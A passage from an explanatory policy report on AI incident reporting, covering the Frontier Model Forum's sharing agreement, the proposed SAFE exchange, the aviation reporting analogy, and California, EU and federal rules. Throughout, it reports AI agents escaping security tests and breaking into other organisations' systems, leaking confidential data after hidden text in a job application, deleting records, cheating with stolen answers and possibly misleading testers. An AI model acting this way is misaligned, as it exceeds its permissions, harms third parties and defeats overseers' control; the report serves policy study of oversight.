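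The Forum states that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it does not explain how in its announcement or later updates on the agreement. For example, it does not say there whether a lawyer screens each item before it goes out or whether recipients learn which company sent it. The only safeguards outsiders can examine are the narrow scope and the limits on use, which they know only from the Forum's own descriptions.

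### The Forum's results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published on 16 February 2026, reports that members had successfully shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the exchange to develop resources on dual-use prompts (requests that could serve either legitimate work or an attack), including guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them. By May the Forum was describing the first year's results as promising, with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

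The Forum gives no counts or cases to support these claims. Outsiders can find out who signed the agreement and which categories it covers, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page still listed the same three categories in June 2026. But they can't tell how many warnings the members exchanged, which flaws they fixed or how long it took. If a researcher tested a known jailbreak on all six companies' models and it failed on every one, the agreement might be the reason, or the companies might have read about the jailbreak elsewhere.

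Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a public collection of working jailbreaks would mostly help attackers. An annual count of warnings, or the typical time between a warning and a fix, would help them much less. The Frontier Model Forum does publish figures on its other work. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), for instance, reports more than $10 million in research funding allocated through its partnership with the AI Safety Fund. Until the Forum publishes comparable figures on the exchange, which it runs, its own account is the only evidence that the exchange works.

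The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It is also exploring ways to share with governments, and wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Expansion would help developers outside the Forum, who now get none of the private warnings. But it would mean trusting more people with material that could do harm if it leaked, and trusting more companies with news about their competitors.

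### The events SAFE would cover

Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE, and the Linux Foundation published the request for comments on 4 August 2026. The draft calls for participation by AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool suppliers, critical infrastructure operators and independent researchers. Most of them could not join the Forum's exchange.

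According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would agree to report an incident in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Suspicion is enough to make the last of these reportable, so a company could not let an agent continue while it waited for proof and then argue that it had nothing to report.

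The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company may explain that its model treated a real system as a simulated one, but it must still report what happened. The model's error makes little difference to the owner of the affected system. The obvious background to the rule is that agents had recently escaped from security tests and reached other companies' systems.

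SAFE's criteria would also cover some events that fall outside the American agencies' definition of a control incident. One example is the case of the agent that leaked a shortlist because of hidden text in a job application. The leak would probably be reportable to SAFE because the agent disclosed confidential information.

The deleted records are a harder case. The agent had permission to be on the customer's servers, and deleting a file does not disclose it, so the event does not clearly meet any of the three criteria. SiliconANGLE describes the channel more broadly, as open to agent misbehaviour and operational near misses as well as security incidents, so the software company could perhaps submit the case even if it had no duty to. Since the cause might well recur elsewhere, a later draft should state plainly that companies may submit such cases.

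Members would also have to report certain near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that these would be the most valuable reports. The software industry's existing procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities are designed for defects that someone can identify, number and patch. An agent that finds and uses access it should not have had may leave nothing to patch, and it may behave differently the next time. If an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, the public never hears about it, but other companies with similar agents would want to know what it tried.

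Krell's argument is good, but it makes the choice of threshold important. A well-protected company may block its agents many times a day, and most of those attempts will be trivial. If members reported them all, SAFE would have the noise problem the Forum warns about. But if each member reported only what it found alarming, the exchange could miss a pattern of events that each looked minor.

### Evidence, review and control of the exchange

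A member with a reportable event would have to preserve detailed evidence. Axios lists prompts, traces of the agent's activity, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), an unsigned commentary, counts nine categories in all, including records of human approval. A company that keeps the logs CoSAI recommends would already have much of this evidence.

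The commentary also argues that a list of required evidence determines which incidents officially exist, because an event without the right records becomes invisible. This is somewhat overstated, since the duty to report depends on what the agent did. A company that finds an unexplained login on another firm's server has something to report even if its logs are poor. But a company that never recorded its agent's actions may not discover the login at all.

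SAFE would review each case across seven layers: models, safeguards, tools, runtime environments, monitoring, human operations and supply chain dependencies. Suppose an agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to enter another company's server. Reviewers would ask why the model treated the password as permission, why no safeguard blocked the login, whether the agent's tools accepted any password it supplied, and why the runtime environment let it reach an outside server. For monitoring, they would ask how long the alarm took, and for human operations, who had left the password in the file. Supply chain dependencies would matter if the agent had come with a faulty component from another supplier.

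If one company reported that its agent had used a password it found in a file, that might be bad luck, but if several did, SAFE could identify a recurring failure and recommend a remedy. The Linux Foundation envisions publishing reusable tests, rules that software can apply directly, detection rules, recommended configurations and guidance on incident response. A test might, for example, plant a decoy password and check whether the agent leaves it alone. Companies could use the test even if they had never sent SAFE a report.

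Under the proposal, SAFE would operate neutrally, with independent governance that represents different parts of the industry, so that no single vendor controls the findings. The same process would apply to open and proprietary systems. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". Beyond these principles, an exchange would need rules on who sits on its board, who may read the original reports and what happens when a board member's own product is at fault. The last of these also matters commercially, because if customers came to insist on SAFE's recommended controls, whoever approved the recommendations would influence which products could sell.

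SAFE has not advanced far since August. The Open Secure AI Alliance still listed it as a current request for comments in early September. There has been no public sign since then that the Alliance has revised or adopted the draft, or that any company has filed a report.

### One incident on SAFE's timetable

The case of the found password also shows how the deadlines would work. A software company's agent is clearing old files for a customer when it finds the password, logs in to the server of the customer's accounting firm and reads the customer's payroll. An engineer discovers this at 10 a.m. on Friday 5 March 2027 and stops the agent. If every period runs from that moment, the company has the following timetable.

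| Date in 2027 | What the company does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 March | Tells the accounting firm that the agent entered its server | As soon as possible |
| Monday 8 March, 10 a.m. | Has told the customer about the exposed payroll data | 72 hours |
| Thursday 11 March | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report | Four business days |
| Sunday 4 April | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days |
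| Thursday 3 June | Provides an update on its repairs | 90 days |

The accounting firm has the most urgent need because it must close the hole and save its own logs, yet the notice it receives is the only one without a fixed deadline. A company acting in good faith would call that afternoon, but a slower one could say for some time that it was still establishing the facts. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach, so a fixed deadline seems worth adding.

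The customer's notice is due after a "credible exposure" of data, according to the draft as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, so the company would not have to prove that anyone had misused the payroll. In this example, the 72 hours include the weekend, but the four business days for SAFE do not.

By Thursday the company probably knows which server the agent entered and what it read, but may not know why the agent did this. SAFE's timetable largely meets the Forum's objection to deadlines that assume a finished investigation, because it starts with an initial report and leaves repairs until later. The repairs could still be unfinished at the 90-day update.

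The public report is the easiest step to avoid. The 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company that expects a lawsuit will nearly always have a legal reason to wait. The exception is reasonable, since publishing too early could expose a vulnerability that the accounting firm has not yet fixed. But unless someone outside the company reviews its reason for waiting, a company that does not want to publish could use the exception to avoid the deadline.

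When the deadlines start running also matters a great deal. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. If time were counted from the event itself, the first three deadlines and the 30 days would all have passed before the company knew of it. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives a company with poor monitoring more time than one with good monitoring.

### The comparison with aviation

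The Linux Foundation cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a precedent for SAFE. NASA runs ASRS, which lets pilots and others in aviation report safety problems confidentially. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can penalise pilots, does not receive the original reports.

A pilot who accidentally climbs above the altitude that air traffic control assigned can send NASA a report with a strip that identifies the pilot. NASA removes the identifying details before anyone else sees the report, and returns the strip as proof of filing without keeping a copy. If the FAA later pursues the violation, the pilot can use the strip to show that they filed a report. The FAA waives the fine if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes, accidents or repeat offenders.

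TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* credits this design with more than a million reports and no breach of a reporter's identity. The commentary is a second-hand source on aviation, and the number of reports does not show how much each feature contributed. Still, each feature removes a plausible reason for a pilot not to report.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and identifies seven dimensions along which such systems can differ. These dimensions also describe how the two AI schemes and the aviation system differ.

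| Dimension | Forum agreement | SAFE draft | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Help members reduce severe risks | Turn incidents into shared controls | Learn from safety problems |
| Who submits and who receives | Six developers, among themselves | Participating organisations, to the exchange | Individuals in aviation, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Flaws, threats and capabilities; no incident needed | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidentiality, continued probing | Aviation safety events |
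| Whether harm has occurred | Mostly not yet | Incidents and certain near misses | Mostly events short of an accident |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Members agree to report; no legal force | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | No published rule | A principle without a procedure | NASA removes names and returns the identity strip |
| After the report | Nine permitted uses | Notices, reviews and recommendations | De-identified reports enter a database |

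In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot argues that aviation's reporting system works because the intermediary, NASA, is public, has no regulatory powers and sells nothing. SAFE has no equivalent and would depend on the participating organisations, with governments only observing. The Alliance's move to the Linux Foundation in September partly answers this objection, since the Foundation is a non-profit and does not regulate anyone. But it is not a public body, and the companies that would file reports also take part in its projects, so a company might reasonably worry about who could see reports of its most serious mistakes.

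Anonymising reports would also be harder than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have made the same altitude error, so a report without a name reveals little about who was flying. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and an agent that breaks into a well-known platform is easy to recognise from the description. SAFE includes de-identification as a principle, but also calls for the company to tell the victim and, when appropriate, publish its own report. Confidentiality could therefore protect the company's detailed evidence and candid analysis, but often not its identity.

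The largest difference is in legal protection. The FAA gives ASRS reporters a limited waiver of its own fines. SAFE offers no protection from regulators or lawsuits, and TinyFish quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The Alliance could not easily change this, because a private alliance cannot waive a regulator's powers or a victim's claim.

Nvidia's account of the analogy also conflates two parts of aviation safety, accident investigation and voluntary reporting. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the harness is the agent's "flight recorder" and that security experts could use its data to choose better controls. The comparison is apt, but flight recorders are mainly used to investigate accidents, which in the United States is the job of a separate government body, the National Transportation Safety Board. ASRS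 depends on people volunteering what they did, and its waiver excludes accidents. Many of the incidents that SAFE would cover, such as a break-in at another company, have already harmed someone and so resemble accidents more than altitude errors. Only SAFE's near misses closely resemble the reports that made the aviation system successful.

### Whether companies will report without a safe harbour

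A safe harbour is a legal promise, within stated limits, not to use a good-faith report against the company that made it. The Alliance is relying on companies to report without one. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams have exchanged information about attackers for years because each expects to need warnings from the others. If the Forum's account is accurate, its agreement is some evidence that direct competitors will share too.

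Companies may also come forward for a practical reason, since a company that expects an incident to be discovered will usually prefer to give its own account first. If an agent has broken into someone else's system, the victim may find the traces and go public. In the week of SAFE's launch, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported sustained and potentially harmful activity by OpenAI and Anthropic models against real people and organisations.

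But sharing threat intelligence is different from what SAFE would require. A company that circulates an attacker's address is usually a victim or a bystander, and doing so makes its security team look competent. The company in the payroll case would be describing its own agent's intrusion, and perhaps the missing control that allowed it, which could lose it customers or lead to a lawsuit. Soriano's evidence also comes from companies that liked the idea enough to take part in a proposal, before any of them had to report anything.

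Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Mark Weatherford of Nvidia was asked in October whether Alliance members would really share with rivals. He said success depended on the participants, and accepted that market pressures would always lead someone to ask whether sharing was best for their own company. He also said the Linux Foundation vets applicants because members might not want certain organisations to take part. Vetting could make members more willing to trust the exchange, but it does nothing about courts or regulators.

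TinyFish makes the legal objection most forcefully. It argues that a victim's lawyer could demand in court the records that a company preserves for SAFE, so a rational company will hold back. This probably exaggerates the extra risk for serious breaches, because in the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve the relevant evidence whether or not it has joined SAFE. SAFE does add a candid written account of the cause, which may be more damaging than the logs because it gives the other side an interpretation of them.

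The objection is stronger for near misses. No one has suffered a loss, nobody outside the company knows of the event, and the company could often let the logs expire as usual. If it reports the event and a similar agent later causes real harm, the report would be evidence that the company had been warned. Companies can therefore most easily and safely leave out the reports that Krell considers most valuable.

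In its working paper *AI Incident Reporting* (2026), the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation concludes that voluntary disclosure cannot work. It attributes systematic under-reporting to competitive and legal pressures and proposes a mandatory system with confidentiality protections. A legal duty would give companies more reason to report events that others are likely to discover. It would have less effect on the reporting of near misses, because an authority cannot easily punish a company for failing to report something that only the company knows about.

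A broad safe harbour would also have a serious drawback. If a report to SAFE protected the software company from all claims, the accounting firm could lose its right to compensation. Companies might also rush to report whatever they feared being sued for. Narrower protection could cover the report and its analysis but still let the victim sue using the underlying logs and other evidence. That would remove much of the legal risk of reporting candidly, though a court or legislature would have to decide how to separate facts from analysis.

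The Alliance could make some improvements without a new law. It could appoint an independent custodian for the original reports, keep the people who read them separate from the reporting company's competitors, and delete identifying details once the analysis is complete. It could also bind members by contract, as the Forum's agreement does, to use what they learn only for safety and security. These steps would not stop a regulator or a victim from using a report, but they would reduce the danger that a rival exploits one.

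Near misses are the best place to start offering legal protection. If regulators promised not to penalise companies for near misses they report promptly, no victim would lose anything, because a near miss has no victim. This promise would also follow the aviation model more closely than a general immunity for AI incidents would. It should exclude deliberate and repeated violations, as the FAA's waiver does. It would also need a firm definition of a near miss, because a company facing a claim would have an incentive to describe its incident as one.

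## Reports to governments

Joining SAFE is voluntary, but a company that fails to send a legally required report can be fined. In July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the European Union required incident reports on general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws. But when AI agents escaped from tests in 2026, it was doubtful whether most of these laws covered their actions.

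### What the laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, are classed as "large" and have further duties. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as SB 53 (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026) but give companies less time to report.

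The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

| | State laws | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | California: January 2026<br>New York and Illinois: start of 2027 | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In practice, from December 2027 |
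| Threshold | "Critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | "Serious incident" | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | California: 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger<br>New York and Illinois: 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | California: Office of Emergency Services<br>New York: DIGIT, a new state agency | The European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities |
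| Confidentiality | California: exempt from public-records requests | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
| Penalty | California: up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027. It concerns only high-risk systems, and an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on those systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Some guides to the article, such as Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, give the original starting date of August 2026.

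Companies can meet the reporting deadlines in California and the EU before they finish investigating. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that under Article 73, a provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. A developer in California may amend its report.

California requires a report to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, and from 2027 it must produce an annual summary without company names. SB 53 has no safe harbour for companies that report. The European Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but that does not stop anyone from using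 the report as evidence.

### Why the breakouts fell outside the state laws

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
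- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, so this was the kind of behavior the legislature had in mind. But nobody was hurt, and the damage was far less than $1 billion.

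That left only the category for deception, whose conditions Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents bypassed their restrictions and used stolen answers, which might count as deceiving OpenAI, or they might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The incident took place during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking skill rather than provoke deception, so the condition about testing was arguably met. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial harm is far less severe than mass casualties.

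California officials later said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. By the end of November, Fischer and Presta could find no breakout that had clearly met the threshold.

Deception is also a poor trigger for reporting because a developer must know what its model was doing, and what this implies about future catastrophes, before it can tell whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that answering these questions requires an investigation. A developer that investigates badly may therefore identify fewer incidents that it has to report.

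An incident that is not reportable can still cause legal trouble. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers incident response and the risks of internal use, and they can be fined for not following the framework. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has said that he is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, citing Politico, says that a group of Republican attorneys general is looking into it too. Investigators can obtain much more information than the short report that SB 53 would have required, but only after an official learns of the incident from someone else.

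### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

In October 2026, Anthropic told the federal government about several unintended actions by its models, including visa applications that one model had filed on the State Department's live website. No state law clearly required Anthropic to disclose the applications, since they injured nobody and the model had not evidently tried to deceive the company.

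The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, the task force first met formally a few days later and assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. This process is broader than the voluntary channel that NIST, the NSA and CISA opened the next day, which focuses on agents that overstep their controls.

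Simon Hedlin and Lizzi C. Lee, in an article published by the Slovenian newspaper Delo, note that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report security incidents, and that the task force is not a regulator. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing security problems, but not to notifying a regulator or meeting a deadline. A bill on AI incident reporting has stalled in Congress.

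"Immediately" is also imprecise. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip in early October. The notice was fairly quick if counted from detection in late September, but the police counted from July and complained of a delay of roughly two months. Michael's process will need to specify when to start counting, and perhaps how soon a company should be able to detect such an event.

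California law lets developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the Office of Emergency Services designates one. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard but fails to do so violates California law. Federal guidance with no penalties of its own could thus become enforceable against companies that choose it.

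Anthropic has privately circulated a draft federal bill. According to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the leaked text would bar states from requiring incident reports, published safety plans or independent evaluations. It would undo most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Wiblin severely criticises the draft, mainly over who could order a company to stop training a dangerous model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the language that overrides state law. The changes Wiblin describes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdown mechanisms, but he doesn't mention any that would let them require incident reports.

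At their summit in September, Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel for their governments to report AI incidents to each other, with the next round of talks planned for November. Lee and Hedlin argue that both governments first need a way to obtain the information from their own companies. The obstacle in the United States is that companies have no federal duty to report incidents. China's government has ample power over its companies, but several agencies share supervision of AI, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs.

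### Whether the EU definition covers a breakout

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The text quoted by DLA Piper (2025) covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
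- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is wider than California's, because it has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and counts violations of rights. But many of its terms are undefined, and it does not mention break-ins. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably would not cover the Hugging Face incident. They cite a legal article for their doubts, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), but it concludes that the incident was reportable, though future incidents may not be.

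Whether an incident fits the definition could depend largely on the data an agent reaches. If an agent entered a European accounting firm's server and read a payroll, as in the earlier example, a regulator could argue that this infringed data-protection obligations, which protect a fundamental right in the EU. An incident in which an agent copied only the answers to a test would be harder to fit into the definition, even if the agent's technique was more alarming.

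The other dispute is whether the Act applies to models still in testing. MLex (2026) explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a test that was supposed to stay in a sandbox but reached real systems.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who describes the Act as "product legislation" built around the moment a product enters the market and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. The New Indian Express reports in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that four members of the European Parliament argue the rules do not cover the testing phase and leave Europeans "unprotected".

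The Commission rejects this, but has described its position in different ways. It told Soares that the obligations run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes another official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

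No court has settled whether the Act's obligations apply from the start of training or only once something escapes. If they apply from the start, a developer must take precautions before any escape. Otherwise, the developer may have to report an escape afterwards but can argue that it had no earlier duty to prevent it.

### The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's practice has been inconsistent. It notified the Commission about Hugging Face. It also filed a report after some of its agents took over DseWiki, a German website for software developers, between May and July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four independent researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, which used the site to store results and leave each other hints. Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received the report but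 would not say when.

OpenAI sent no formal report about RubyGems, a software-sharing platform that its agents infiltrated in May, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents the failure to report as a breach of EU rules, but acknowledges that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

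The Commission started with informal contacts. At the end of July, its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 29 August.

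In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described it as the first test of the Act's enforcement. The Commission had found the information the companies volunteered insufficient, and wanted to know more about their security, external evaluations and monitoring of how people use their models. The inquiry therefore covers much more than whether OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face was adequate. A panel of independent scientists is advising the AI Office.

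The Commission's inquiry is still at an early stage. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls a request for information a preliminary tool. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Fischer and Presta mention no outcome in their account of 30 November.

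### The Medicare breach and late notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox.

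The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the manner of the notice, and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI apologised, admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation, and is now working with the government on reporting procedures. In November, Australia announced its plan for mandatory notification.

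For most of the 84 days between the breach and the notice, OpenAI did not know the breach had happened. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, said the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI selecting material for people to examine. That partly explains the slow discovery, but not the wait of about a month between discovery and notice. A government office that receives the notice in a general inbox may lose more time before the right person reads it.

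The laws in the table would not have solved Australia's problem. SB 53 and both EU articles direct reports to a regulator rather than to the owner of the affected system. Even if the Medicare breach had been reportable in California, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state's emergency office, not to the Australian government. SAFE proposes that companies notify the victim first.

In response, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share incident details immediately, so that governments could understand events in real time. Two days later, Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was "confident" that it had identified an incident. He would not commit to a timeline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore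 would set one.

A company that reports only when it is confident decides for itself how long to investigate. It can instead send a short warning on reasonable suspicion and a full analysis later. This would satisfy both the governments that want a deep analysis and those that want to hear at once, a difference Lehane fairly pointed out. With a two-line warning in August, Australia could have secured the portal and saved its logs.

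### Broad and narrow triggers

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a broad legal definition of an incident will bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies will share less with each other if doing so can create a duty to report. GovAI's brief of September 2026 starts from the opposite concern. The public learned of the recent breakouts from independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the AI companies themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations:

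1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it possible to establish more reliably whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, to encourage companies to report early and candidly.
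7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that the whole industry receives the lessons.

The Forum's warning about noise applies mainly to near misses. Including internal tests would add incidents, but these could be just as serious as incidents outside the company. The other recommendations concern what happens after an incident is discovered. Knowing whose agent was responsible could even reduce noise. The agents on DseWiki identified themselves as OpenAI's, but victims cannot rely on agents to do so.

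So far the narrow laws have produced too little information rather than too much. Four large developers made roughly 30 disclosures between July and October, according to TechRadar, which suggests that a regulator could easily have read a report on every unauthorised action they chose to disclose. There would probably be far more near misses to report, and critics already consider the AI Office's staff of around 125 too small.

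As a compromise, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring companies to submit brief reports on a wide range of events and detailed reports on a much narrower range. Companies could cover non-urgent events in periodic reports, where they could combine events and remove identifying details. Unlike SB 53, their proposal would select the events most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failed safeguards would qualify, even if nobody was harmed.

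For near misses, a quarterly summary seems better than an individual report on every blocked action or no duty to report. Officials could learn from it that agents at three companies had begun to look for passwords in old files, without having to read thousands of alerts. The law would still need to require individual reports on the most serious near misses, such as an agent that left its sandbox and was stopped just before it entered a hospital's systems.

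The Forum's concern about voluntary sharing is harder to dismiss. California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident. If the developer tells other companies about an agent's odd behaviour, that message could later help to prove that it had already discovered the incident when it sent the message. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise engineers to say nothing until the company has decided whether the event is reportable. A broader definition would give lawyers reason to offer this advice about more events.

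But a legislature can address this without keeping the definition narrow. The law could say that sharing a warning does not by itself start a reporting deadline or count as an admission, which is close to what the Forum wants. GovAI's proposed safe harbours would reduce the same fear about reporting to the authorities. Companies would still have reason to hesitate, because neither measure would necessarily prevent a victim from suing.

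### Companies that are not frontier developers

Both the Forum and GovAI concentrate on frontier developers. In the earlier example of the deleted customer records, the company that ran the agent had downloaded an open-weight model and had not trained any model at frontier scale. None of the three state laws would require the company to report. Article 55 applies to the model's provider, and an agent that clears old files is probably not a high-risk system under Article 73. The model's developer might be covered, but it cannot see what happens on the software company's machines.

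Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should extend along the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. Their memo responds to the RAISE Act, which selects developers by the money and computing power used in training. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, because a modest model with access to a company's payment system can do more damage than a stronger one that only answers questions.

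Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread between devices. No frontier developer would have needed to be involved, and none would necessarily have noticed. They also report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

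Those numbers also show why extending the duty would be difficult. A few frontier developers can afford lawyers and investigators, but a small business that uses an agent for its invoices may not even recognise an incident. Matias and Zhang accept that reporting has to become cheaper, and that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows. They add that, for companies of every size, training can give models an incentive to mislead the people who test them or investigate an incident.

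California's law encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models and lets members of the public submit reports, although the emergency office does not have to review reports from the public. The legislature also acknowledged that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it does not have to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident.

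## Public incident records and flaw reports

Reports to governments and industry exchanges are mostly not public. Public databases instead collect material that has already been published, such as news articles, court filings and company announcements. Anyone can search them, and most statistics about AI incidents come from them. But those statistics depend on what journalists, victims and companies choose to publish.

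### From a news story to a database entry

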